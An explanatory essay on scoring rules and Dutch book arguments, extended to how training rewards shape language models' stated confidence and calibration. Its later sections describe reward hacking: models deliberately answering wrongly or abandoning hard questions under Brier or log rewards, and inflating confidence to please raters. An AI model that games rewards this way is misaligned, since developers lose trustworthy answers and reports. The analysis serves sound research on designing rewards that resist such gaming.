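Patrick Maher replied, according to Weatherson's *Begging the Question and Bayesians*, that arguments of this kind tend to beg the question against the most interesting opponents of probabilism. Weatherson adds that Maher's own argument, from a representation theorem, has the same fault. The difficulty lies in the step from single bets to the whole set. The two credences of 0.6 sanction a price of 60 cents for each ticket, but they sanction $1.20 for the pair only if values add up, and an opponent of additive credences has no reason to grant that. Christensen responded in 2004 by restricting the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money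 and value every dollar equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this brings preferences back in. A simple agent's sure loss results from a combination of beliefs and preferences, so it doesn't follow that the same beliefs are defective in everyone else.

The encyclopedia also says that the usual test of a fair bet, that its expected value is zero, assumes part of the conclusion, namely that a person's credence that a claim is false equals 1 minus their credence that it is true. Without that assumption, the person with the rain ticket weights both the 40-cent gain and the 60-cent loss by 0.6, so the ticket looks like a loss of 12 cents. The price that looks fair is 50 cents, and the bookmaker makes nothing on two tickets at that price. But if the person thinks of the ticket as a $1 prize with weight 0.6, it is worth 60 cents again. Ramsey had this inconsistency in mind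 when he said it was absurd for a choice to depend on how an offer is worded.

So the Dutch book reveals a defect in credences as a person uses them to value options. That is enough for people who think guiding choices is part of what makes something a credence, but others will want an argument about accuracy.

### From an umbrella to a loss

In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) starts from the practical value of beliefs and arrives at the scoring rules that the accuracy-first side uses. He assumes that Alice maximizes expected utility and that her credences obey the probability axioms, since otherwise she would be open to a Dutch book. He then asks how much her credence in rain is worth to her.

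Alice has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Her utilities are:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | −1 | −2 |
| Leave it at home | −4 | 0 |

If her credence in rain is *x*, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −*x* − 2(1 − *x*) = *x* − 2, and leaving it has −4*x*. Taking it is better exactly when *x* is above 2/5. This is a threshold problem, so her choice depends only on whether her credence is above that cutoff.

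To turn the table into a loss, we first remove whatever Alice can't avoid. If it rains, she loses at least 1 whichever option she picks, so we subtract 1 from both losses in that column. This leaves a loss of 3 for being caught without the umbrella and a loss of 2 for carrying it on a dry day. We then divide both by their sum, 5, which Levinstein calls the stakes. Alice loses 3/5 if it rains and her credence in rain was 2/5 or less, 2/5 if it stays dry and her credence was above 2/5, and nothing otherwise.

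The same steps work for any choice between two acts. With a cutoff of *q*, and leaving the stakes aside, the loss is

- 1 − *q* if the claim is true and the credence is *q* or less;
- *q* if the claim is false and the credence is above *q*.

Suppose Alice's credence is 0.7 but she acts on some other number. If she acts on 0.9, she still takes the umbrella, so her expected loss doesn't change. If she acts on 0.3, she leaves it at home, and her expected loss is 0.7 × 3/5 = 0.42 instead of 0.3 × 2/5 = 0.12. The difference of 0.30 is the distance between her credence and the cutoff. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) gives the general rule that acting on the wrong side of a cutoff adds an expected loss equal to the distance between the true probability and the cutoff, while acting on the right side adds none, however far off the number is.

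The loss from one threshold problem is therefore a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. The zero-one score is this loss with a cutoff of one half.

### Averaging over the cutoffs

Alice usually forms a credence before she knows what she will need it for. She might use the forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella, book a picnic or buy tickets to a ball game, and each decision has its own cutoff and stakes.

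Levinstein first supposes that only two problems are possible. Alice thinks there is an even chance of a problem with cutoff ½ and stakes of 1, and an even chance of one with cutoff ⅔ and stakes of 15. Being on the right side of ⅔ matters far more to her, and she weights each cutoff by its probability times its stakes, which gives 0.5 and 7.5. But if her credence is 0.6, she could act on 0.55 or 0.65 just as well, because no cutoff lies between those numbers. Adding cutoffs narrows the gaps, and the gaps vanish when every number between 0 and 1 is a possible cutoff. Let *m*(*q*) be the probability density of a cutoff at *q* multiplied by the stakes Alice expects there. Her expected loss from a credence of *x* is then

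*g*₁(*x*) = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − *q*) *m*(*q*) d*q* if the claim is true, and

*g*₀(*x*) = ∫₀ˣ *q* *m*(*q*) d*q* if it is false.

The first integral adds up the choices where Alice wasn't confident enough to act on a true claim, and the second adds up those where she was confident enough to act on a false one. In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish published the general result that (*g*₁, *g*₀) is a proper scoring rule for any weight *m* that is never negative, and strictly proper if *m* is positive almost everywhere. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), Shuford and colleagues had derived the Brier and log cases in 1966, and Schervish clarified what they meant.

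*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) states the converse of the theorem, that every sufficiently regular proper score for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of this kind. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) explains that the regularity conditions rule out meaningless scores, such as one that imposes an infinite loss whatever the forecast. It loosely compares the result to how a Fourier transform breaks a signal into simple waves.

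A graph of Alice's best expected utility shows why the average is strictly proper. In the umbrella problem, her best expected utility is the higher of −4*p* and *p* − 2, where *p* is her credence. The graph is two straight lines that meet at 2/5, where the slope jumps by 5, the size of the stakes. If she acts on some other number *a*, she gets the value at *p* of the line that is on top at *a*, so every *a* on the same side of the bend gives her the same result. Averaging over many problems gives a graph with many small bends, and if a cutoff can fall anywhere, the graph becomes a smooth curve with no straight stretches. Acting on *a* then gives Alice the value at *p* of the tangent to the curve at *a*. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at *a*, so she does best only when *a* equals *p*. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes the curve as the value of a portfolio of future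 decisions, and its curvature near each point measures how much of the portfolio has a cutoff there.

### What each scoring rule assumes about decisions

Equal weight on all cutoffs gives the Brier score. With *m*(*q*) = 2, the first integral is (1 − *x*)² and the second is *x*². Levinstein describes a bet that matches this exactly. Someone will offer Alice a ticket that pays $2 if it rains, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. With a credence of 0.7, she should buy at any price below $1.40. If she acts as though her credence were 0.9, she also buys between $1.40 and $1.80. The price falls in that range one time in five, and she then overpays by 20 cents on average, so her expected loss from acting on 0.9 instead of 0.7 is 4 cents. This matches the 0.04 difference between her expected Brier scores, which are 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.21 for reporting 0.7.

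If *m*(*q*) = 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), the integrals are −ln *x* and −ln(1 − *x*), which is the log score written as a penalty. This weight grows without limit as *q* approaches 0 or 1. The spherical score, a third strictly proper rule, comes from *m*(*q*) = 1/(2*q*² − 2*q* + 1)^(3/2), which is highest at one half. Its penalty is 1 − *x*/√(*x*² + (1 − *x*)²) for a true claim and 1 − (1 − *x*)/√(*x*² + (1 − *x*)²) for a false one. The table compares the weights and the expected penalty for two errors under each rule.

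| Rule | Weight at cutoff 0.5 | Weight at cutoff 0.01 | Cost of acting on 0.4 when the credence is 0.6 | Cost of acting on 0.0001 when the credence is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.0001 |
| Log | 4 | 101 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Spherical | 2.8 | 1.03 | 0.055 | 0.00005 |

The Brier score penalizes the first error about 400 times as much as the second, but the log score penalizes it only about twice as much. The right score depends on the decisions the credence will guide. Levinstein's example for the log score is his credence that his house will burn down within a year. At 0.01 he would pay a good deal for insurance, and at 0.0001 he wouldn't. The fit is imperfect because he would act the same at one in a million as at one in ten million, while the log score keeps distinguishing between ever smaller credences. Its total weight is infinite, so it matches no set of decisions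 with limited stakes. For rain he prefers the spherical score, since most choices about umbrellas and picnics depend on whether rain is more likely than not.

The theorem also gives a practical reason to reject the absolute-value measure, which the accuracy-first side finds hard to exclude. A penalty of 1 − *x* for truths requires *m*(*q*) to be 1/(1 − *q*), while a penalty of *x* for falsehoods requires it to be 1/*q*. These agree only at *q* = 1/2, so no mix of decisions produces the measure. The exponents of 3/2 and 3 that Daoust and Côté-Bouchard suggest for stockbrokers and doctors fail in the same way. A doctor who worries most about missing a rare disease can instead put extra weight on low cutoffs, and the resulting rule will still be strictly proper.

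Someone who might face any choice thus has the same incentive as someone graded by a strictly proper scoring rule. They expect to do best by acting on exactly the credence they have. But if they know they will face one particular choice, their credence only needs to be on the right side of its cutoff. Alice's credence could move from 0.7 to 0.41 or to 1, and she would still take the umbrella. The practical value of a credence is the same kind of quantity in both cases, and the incentives differ because of how many cutoffs have positive weight.

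### The assumptions

Levinstein makes three simplifying assumptions about the choices, and each can fail when a developer trains a model.

- **Acts do not change the event.** Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. A bribe to the boss does affect a promotion, and a credence that the promotion will come is different from a credence that it will come given the bribe. A model's advice can likewise change what its user goes on to do.
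- **Credences do not change the event.** A coin lands heads no more often because someone expects heads. A published forecast of a bank's failure, by contrast, could help to bring it about.
- **Beliefs have no payoff of their own.** Levinstein sets aside the pleasure of believing that one's colleagues are fond of one. A rater who likes confident answers gives a model a payoff for the stated number itself.

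The theorem also requires people to act well on their credences. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains this for medical classifiers. Interpreting a scoring rule as a mixture of losses from errors assumes that whoever uses the probability sets the right cutoff for those losses. If a hospital treats only patients whose predicted risk is above 50%, when the relative harm of each error justifies treating anyone above 10%, a better probability may not improve any decision.

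When Alice has credences in many claims, Levinstein adds up a separate score for each, so he has to say which claim a given choice is a bet on. If Alice wants her umbrella for snow as well as rain, taking it is a bet on "rain or snow". If she would leave it at home in very light rain, taking it is a bet on something narrower. The score therefore depends on how finely she divides up the possibilities. Levinstein has no general answer to how finely she should divide them, but leans towards the finest division she can manage.

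### Where the choice of rule makes a difference

The practical and accuracy-first approaches support the same general rules, probabilism and conditionalization. Both also imply that free evidence never has negative expected value, which I. J. Good proved for practical decisions in 1967. But the rules don't determine which evidence is worth more, since that depends on the weights.

Suppose Alice's credence that her team won tonight is 0.5. She can look up who pitched, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or she can try a source that has a 20% chance of telling her the result and otherwise tells her nothing. Levinstein calculates the expected penalty after each. On the Brier score, it is 0.1875 for looking up the pitcher and 0.2 for trying the source, so she should look up the pitcher. On the log score, it is about 0.56 for looking up the pitcher and 0.55 for trying the source, so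 she should try the source. If her upcoming decisions need near-certainty, the source is more useful because it might tell her the result, while looking up the pitcher can't move her credence beyond 0.75 or 0.25.

The same thing happens when people compare forecasters. In the data that *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) examines, the Brier and log scores rank two forecasts differently, and the paper finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule to another. Levinstein would choose a rule based on the decisions that the forecasts are for. For some comparisons, the choice of rule doesn't matter. If Alice would trust either of two experts completely, and one will announce 0.8 or 0.2 while the other will announce 0.6 or 0.4, the bolder expert is the better one to ask under every strictly proper rule.

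Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, locate the disagreement more precisely. They study long sequences of forecasts and split each score into calibration and refinement, their term for the part that depends on discrimination. Any decision problem under uncertainty, including those with more than two options, generates a proper scoring rule. The calibration part of that rule's score equals the regret of a person who acts on the forecasts, meaning how much better they would have done by acting on the true frequency each time they saw a given forecast. Foster and Hart prove that if the calibration error of forecasts goes to zero under the Brier score, it does so under every bounded proper rule. The proof doesn't cover the log score, which is unbounded. Good calibration therefore serves all users with bounded utilities at once. Rankings by refinement, however, can differ between rules.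 Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on the spherical score.

### What the two camps still dispute

Both camps can accept Schervish's theorem, since it is a mathematical result, and still disagree about why closeness to the truth is worth having. Levinstein says that the theorem doesn't doom the accuracy-first project, and that a measure built from expected decisions still has some claim to measure epistemic value, because it scores a credence before anyone has a particular use for it.

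The accuracy-first argument assumes a strictly proper measure and concludes that credences should obey the axioms, while Levinstein assumes that a person's credences obey the axioms and concludes that she will use a strictly proper measure. Each argument's conclusion is the premise that the other has trouble defending, but using both would be circular. To justify the axioms, a practical philosopher therefore still needs a Dutch book or a representation theorem, both of which face objections. An accuracy-first philosopher still needs a reason for strict properness that doesn't appeal to decisions.

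The two views also differ over claims on which no decision will ever depend, such as whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd. The accuracy-first camp holds that a credence of 0.99 that it is odd falls short in the same way as any other unfounded confidence. On Levinstein's account, it is a defect only to the extent that Alice thinks she might one day have to bet on it, which is hardly at all. This counts against the practical view for anyone who thinks that ignorance is bad in itself. But the view also explains why some claims should get more weight than others in an overall score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler complain that the accuracy-first camp has no neutral way to assign those weights, while Levinstein can take them from the choices a person expects to face.

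The two justifications differ most in practice when holding a belief is itself beneficial. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.5 that Alice's colleagues like her, but she would be happier at 0.9. If she expects decisions like the $2 ticket with the random price, the extra confidence will cost her (0.9 − 0.5)², or 16 cents. If the happiness is worth a dollar to her, a practical justification that counts every payoff favors 0.9. The accuracy-first justification favors 0.5 however much the happiness is worth. Levinstein's third assumption rules out such cases, but he adopts it for simplicity and doesn't derive it from the practical view.

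## What should each kind of reward make a model report?

In training, the reward depends on what a model writes, so it can favor a report that differs from the model's credence. To work out which report a reward favors, we can imagine a model that always writes whatever has the highest expected reward. For each question, the model has a credence *p* that its best answer is right. It can give that answer, give one that is certain to be wrong, or decline to answer, and it can state any confidence *r* from 0 to 1. Real training only approximates such a model. If a trained model's reports differ from the ones derived here, the cause is something other than the expected reward, such as imperfect optimization or grader mistakes.

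### Next-token prediction

Pretraining uses a strictly proper score, so a model's expected loss is lowest when the probability it gives each possible next token equals how often that token follows in the training text. If 40% of the people who write a certain sentence end it with the same wrong date, the best probability for that date is 0.4. Likewise, the best forecast after "my confidence, as a percentage, is" matches the distribution of numbers that writers put there. A model trained only in this way should state the confidence that the writer of such a text would state, which may differ from its own.

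Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of training leads to confident falsehoods even if the training text contains no errors. They first show that the loss pushes a network towards a weak form of calibration. Take every statement to which the network gives a probability above some cutoff. Let *Q* be the total probability it gives them, and *F* the share of the training text that they make up. Multiply their probabilities by a factor *s*, then rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. The expected loss changes by

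−*F* ln *s* + ln(1 − *Q* + *Qs*),

which has a slope of *Q* − *F* at *s* = 1. If *Q* and *F* differ, a small change in *s* lowers the loss, so a network at the minimum has *Q* = *F*.

A network that fits the text this well has to spread probability over plausible statements that it can't tell apart. For a birthday it can't infer, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will also state the wrong dates without hedging, because people write birthdays that way. The uncertainty is in how the model spreads probability over dates, which a reader of a single answer doesn't see.

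A model that always writes "I don't know" avoids these errors but fits the text badly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that makes no errors can't be calibrated in this sense. Their conclusion doesn't count against calibrated reports, because their *Q* and *F* measure how well a network matches a body of text, while a stated confidence of 70% is about whether an answer is true.

### The correctness-only reward

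The correctness-only reward has an expected value of *p*, which doesn't depend on the stated confidence *r*. The model should therefore give its best answer, but it can report any confidence without changing its expected reward.

This reward encourages guessing but doesn't favor overconfidence in the stated number, although Damani and colleagues write that it encourages "overconfident guessing". An answer with a 1% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, while "I don't know" gets nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that declining is never optimal under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right. But the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so the expected reward for a guess is the same whether the model reports 0.01 or 0.99. If correctness-only training makes stated confidence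 worse, the cause must be something else, perhaps habits the model already had or side effects of the changes that improved its answers.

### A preference model's reward

In RLHF the reward is a prediction of what raters will like, so the best report depends on the raters. If they can't check the answers, their rating depends on the stated confidence but not on whether the answer is true. The model should then report whichever number they like best, regardless of its credence. For example, it should always report 1 if they prefer confident answers, or always 0.8 if they prefer a little modesty.

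Checking every answer isn't enough to fix this. Suppose a model has credence *p* in its answer and reports confidence *r*, and raters add *r* points if the answer is right and subtract *r* points if it is wrong. The expected rating is *pr* − (1 − *p*)*r* = (2*p* − 1)*r*, so the model should report 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if it is below.

Now suppose the raters check a share *s* of the answers and subtract the Brier score from the rating of those. To each of the rest they add a small bonus of *br* for sounding sure. For a given answer, the best report is

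*r* = *p* + (1 − *s*)*b*/(2*s*),

up to a maximum of 1. With *b* = 0.2, the model should inflate its confidence by 0.1 if the raters check half the answers, and by 0.4 if they check a fifth. This is the kind of case that Levinstein set aside when he assumed that beliefs have no payoff of their own. Approval draws out a model's credence only if the raters know the truth, grade as a strictly proper scoring rule would, and don't care about the number for its own sake.

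### Credit for declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues want to change the grading so that declining is sometimes the best choice. They pick a threshold *t* and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points, and a threshold of 0 is the correctness-only reward again. A model with a credence of 0.4 expects 0.2 points for answering when *t* is 0.25 and −0.2 when *t* is 0.5, so it should answer in the first case and decline in the second.

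This is a threshold problem, like Alice's choice about the umbrella. At a threshold of 0.5, a model with a credence of 0.51 and one with a credence of 0.99 should both answer, so the grader can't distinguish them.

The proposal first appeared in the September 2025 preprint and was aimed at benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Of ten influential benchmarks, nine marked answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth gave some credit for expressing uncertainty. Exams such as earlier versions of the American SAT had already penalized wrong answers. The preprint proposed also writing the threshold into each question, in what it called "explicit confidence targets", and doing this in the main benchmarks instead of in separate tests for falsehoods. It used the term "behavioral calibration" for answering and declining correctly at every threshold, which doesn't require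 a model to state a number.

The final version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. In it, "accuracy" means success rate, and questions that state their own grading are called "open rubric" questions. The grading it mostly describes gives 1 point for a right answer, *t* for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the earlier version's scores. The final version also corrects the penalty for *t* = 0.75, which the preprint gave as 2.

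The *Nature* version adds a test of the incentives on developers. Four leading models of the time answered 4,326 factual questions, with and without a safeguard that made the model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered the success rate of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who watched that figure would have dropped the safeguard. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same pattern. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative average scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points, because they answered too often even though they had been told the threshold. An ideal reward-maximizer would never score below zero on average, because it can always decline.

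Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in their questions. A model could learn to follow every threshold stated in a test and still have no incentive to decline when a question doesn't state one. The grading also has no category for hedged answers such as "probably 1912, but check".

### A scoring rule, alone and with a reward for being right

A strictly proper scoring rule gets a model to report its exact credence when the answer is fixed. But the usual proof assumes that the forecaster has no influence on the event, while a model picks its own answer and so picks the claim whose probability it is forecasting.

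If the reward is just the Brier score with its sign reversed, a model that gives its best answer and honestly reports its credence *p* in that answer has an expected reward of −*p*(1 − *p*), which is −0.24 at a credence of 0.4. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports a confidence of 0 gets 0, the highest possible reward. Even a model with a credence of 0.99 does slightly better by deliberately answering wrongly. A model that always did this would report its confidence honestly and with perfect calibration while getting every answer wrong.

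*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls it confidence reward hacking when a model deliberately answers wrongly, or declines to answer where declining counts as wrong, so that a low stated confidence will be well calibrated.

Damani and colleagues avoid it by adding the correctness reward to the scoring rule. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence in both cases. The expected reward is

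*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*r* − *p*)².

Both parts of their theorem follow from the right-hand side. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the model reports *r* = *p*. That maximum is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and gains nothing by deliberately giving a worse one.

The table gives the expected rewards for a model whose best answer is right with probability 0.4. Under the grading of Kalai and colleagues, "giving up" means declining to answer. Under the other rewards, it means giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating confidence 0. The approval row assumes that raters never check the answer and that their rating equals the model's stated confidence.

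| Reward | Best answer, reporting 0.4 | Best answer, reporting 1 | Giving up | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | Give its best answer with any number |
| Approval of confidence | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 | Give any answer and report 1 |
| Threshold of 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | Answer |
| Threshold of 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | Decline |
| Brier score alone | −0.24 | −0.60 | 0 | Give up |
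| Log score alone | −0.67 | −∞ | 0 | Give up |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.08 | −0.80 | 0 | Give up |
| Correctness plus the log score | −0.27 | −∞ | 0 | Give up |
| Correctness minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0 | Give its best answer and report 0.4 |

Doubling the weight on the Brier score in RLCR makes honest effort worth *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. The model should then try on easy questions and give up on hard ones. For a reward of correctness plus the log score, Tan and colleagues put the cutoff for *p* at about 0.65. They warn that developers could miss this selective failure because the overall success rate may keep rising while the model abandons its hardest questions.

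### Which rewards rule out giving up?

A model can also give up only part of the time. If its best answer is right with probability 0.4, it can lower its chance of being right to 0.1 by giving that answer a quarter of the time and writing gibberish otherwise. In this way it can reach any chance between 0 and *p*, the probability that its best answer is right. A reward therefore rules out gaming only if the expected reward for an honest report never falls as the chance of being right goes up.

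Write *f*(*r*) for the reward for a right answer at stated confidence *r*, and *g*(*r*) for the reward for a wrong one. An honest model expects *W*(*p*) = *p* *f*(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *g*(*p*). The slope of *W* is

*f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*) + [*p* *f*′(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *g*′(*p*)].

If honesty is optimal, the bracket is zero, because a small change in the report around *r* = *p* has no first-order effect on the expected reward. So *W* never falls if the reward for a right answer is at least as large as the reward for a wrong one at every level of confidence.

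Damani and colleagues state this condition for rewards that pay a fixed bonus for a right answer and subtract a scoring rule. At every stated confidence *r*, the bonus must be at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. For the Brier score, that difference is (1 − *r*)² − *r*² = 1 − 2*r*, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − *r*)/*r*), which grows without limit as *r* approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

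Tan and colleagues extend the result to rewards whose bonus varies with the stated confidence. They prove that a smooth pair *f* and *g* is "weakly non-hackable", meaning that neither misreporting nor giving up ever raises the expected reward, exactly when it meets three conditions:

1. *r* *f*′(*r*) + (1 − *r*) *g*′(*r*) = 0 for every *r* between 0 and 1.
2. *f* never falls and *g* never rises as *r* increases.
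3. At confidences close to 0, a right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition is the equation Norton used to show how the penalty for truths determines the penalty for falsehoods. The third needs checking only near zero confidence because the second prevents the gap between *f* and *g* from narrowing as confidence rises. If *f* always rises and *g* always falls, the reward is "strictly non-hackable", and only an honest report of the best answer gets the highest expected reward. RLCR passes this strict test, with *f* and *g* both equal to 0 at zero confidence. The Brier score alone fails the third condition because, at zero confidence, it gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correctness-only reward passes the weak test but not the strict one.

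The log score can still be used if the model can't state a confidence of exactly 0. Tan and colleagues have models choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and convert it so that the lowest possible confidence is 1/202. With the log score weighted by about 0.19, a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one at every confidence the model can state. Rounding does little harm in general, because under any weakly non-hackable reward, one of the two available confidences on either side of the model's credence is still a best report.

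Sometimes a developer wants a model to give up, because a speculative answer could spread a falsehood. Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting *f*(*t*) from *f* and *g*(*t*) from *g*. The expected reward for honest effort then falls as the credence rises towards *t* and grows as it rises above *t*, but the model won't switch from giving up to trying at *t*. Applied to RLCR with *t* = 0.3, the change makes honest effort worth (*p* − 0.3)² and giving up worth 0.09, so the model should give up until its credence exceeds 0.6. Reducing the reward for a right answer from 1 to 0.7, and leaving the Brier penalty alone, makes honest effort worth *p*(*p* − 0.3), so the model switches at 0.3.

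### From one threshold to all of them

The grading of Kalai and colleagues is also non-hackable, but it draws out only one fact about the credence. Two groups, led by Jiayun Wu and Sean Wu, got more from it by averaging over thresholds. The model states a confidence *r*, and the grader treats it as having answered at every threshold below *r* and declined at every threshold above. If *w*(*t*) is the weight on threshold *t*, the rewards are

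*f*(*r*) = ∫₀ʳ *w*(*t*) d*t* for a right answer, and

*g*(*r*) = −∫₀ʳ *w*(*t*) *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t* for a wrong one.

Tan and colleagues prove that this average is weakly non-hackable for any continuous, nonnegative weight that gives finite rewards, and strictly non-hackable if the weight is positive everywhere. Conversely, every weakly non-hackable reward is an average of this kind plus a constant for right answers and a constant for wrong answers, with the first at least as large as the second.

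No one can game the average. At each threshold *t*, an honest model's expected reward is (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*) if its credence *p* is above *t*, and 0 otherwise. Neither amount falls as *p* rises, so the average can't fall either.

These averages are also Schervish's mixtures of decisions. Take his two integrals, in which *m*(*q*) is the weight on decisions with cutoff *q*. Reversing their signs to turn losses into rewards and differentiating gives (1 − *r*) *m*(*r*) for a true claim and −*r* *m*(*r*) for a false one. Differentiating *f* and *g* above gives *w*(*r*) and −*w*(*r*) *r*/(1 − *r*). Both pairs match if

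*m*(*t*) = *w*(*t*)/(1 − *t*).

Levinstein calls the factor 1/(1 − *t*) the stakes. It is the sum of the 1 point a model misses by declining when its answer was right and the *t*/(1 − *t*) points it loses by answering when it was wrong. So *m* is the weight on each threshold multiplied by the stakes at that threshold.

For RLCR, as for the Brier score, *m* is 2 at every cutoff, so *w*(*t*) = 2(1 − *t*). The integrals then give 1 − (1 − *r*)² for a right answer and −*r*² for a wrong one, which are the RLCR rewards. Training with RLCR therefore gives a model the same incentives as the exam of Kalai and colleagues would if the model had to state its confidence before seeing the threshold and low thresholds were more likely than high ones.

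If all thresholds are equally likely, the rewards are *r* for a right answer and *r* + ln(1 − *r*) for a wrong one. The ideal model still reports *p*, but reporting too high loses more than reporting too low by the same amount. With a credence of 0.6, reporting 0.8 loses 0.077 in expected reward and reporting 0.4 loses 0.038, whereas under RLCR either error loses 0.04. Tan and colleagues arrange weakly non-hackable rewards on a spectrum, with the equally-likely-thresholds reward at the underconfident end, RLCR in between, and the correctness-only reward, which penalizes neither error, at the overconfident end. The choice among the strictly non-hackable rewards matters only when a model can't report its credence exactly, which is true of real models.

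For the correctness-only reward, *w* and *m* are zero everywhere, leaving only the constant of 1 for a right answer. This rewards knowledge but involves no decision that depends on confidence. A single threshold puts all the weight at one point, so the report only has to fall on the correct side of it. The exact credence is the unique best report only if the reward puts weight on cutoffs throughout the range from 0 to 1 and the model has to report before it is told which cutoff applies. If the question states the threshold, as in an open rubric, the model needs a good credence to choose well across many questions but does not have to state it.

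Rewards therefore divide by whether they respond to confidence across all cutoffs, and this division doesn't match the one between accuracy and usefulness. Averaging the exam score, a practical payoff, over enough thresholds produces the RLCR reward. But rewarding accuracy by the absolute-value measure, even with a bonus of 1 for a right answer, gives a model with a credence of 0.4 a reason to report 0.

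## Do approval and correctness rewards spoil calibration?

Given the incentives in the previous section, next-token prediction should leave a model's answer probabilities calibrated, at least on subjects where the training text is mostly right. A reward for approval should move stated confidence to whatever level raters like best. The correctness-only reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so it gives no reason to expect a change in either direction. Experiments support the first two predictions fairly well. However, correctness-only training makes models more confident, and whether it also makes them worse calibrated depends on the measure.

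### Early measurements, 2022–2023

Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the possible answers by letter and the model only had to pick one, the probabilities it gave the letters closely matched how often each was right. Larger models were better calibrated, and including a few solved examples in the prompt also improved calibration. The models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. But the results depended heavily on the format of the question. Replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

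The same researchers briefly tested models trained with RLHF, which at first looked badly calibrated. They corrected most of the miscalibration by adjusting the temperature, *T*, which raises each option's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two options and *T* = 2.5, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86, and 0.9 becomes 0.71. The same temperature worked on three separate evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had made the probabilities more extreme by a fairly uniform amount without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

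OpenAI published a similar comparison in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the probabilities the pretrained model gave to the four answer letters were close to how often those answers were correct. After post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, they were much further off. Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain this, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI gave them. But OpenAI compared only the start and end of post-training, so the results don't show which stage made calibration worse.

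### Why pretraining calibrates meanings as well as words

A calibrated probability for the letter B on a multiple-choice question is a forecast of one token. It is less obvious why a model should be calibrated when it can phrase an answer in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration in such cases by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group matched the reference answer.

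Nakkiran and colleagues give an explanation that resembles the rescaling argument of Kalai and colleagues, applied to meanings. Suppose a model gives its favorite answer a probability of 70% on many questions, and that answer is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the answer's probability, summed over all its wordings, to 60% and raising everything else in proportion would cut the expected log loss by about 0.02 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. They also assume that the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training text, so the argument doesn't cover subjects on which most writers are wrong.

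An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing its first word, how likely it is to reach each answer. A model can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but not when the question requires a long calculation. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. On grade-school mathematics, the models whose answers the add-ons predicted well were also better calibrated.

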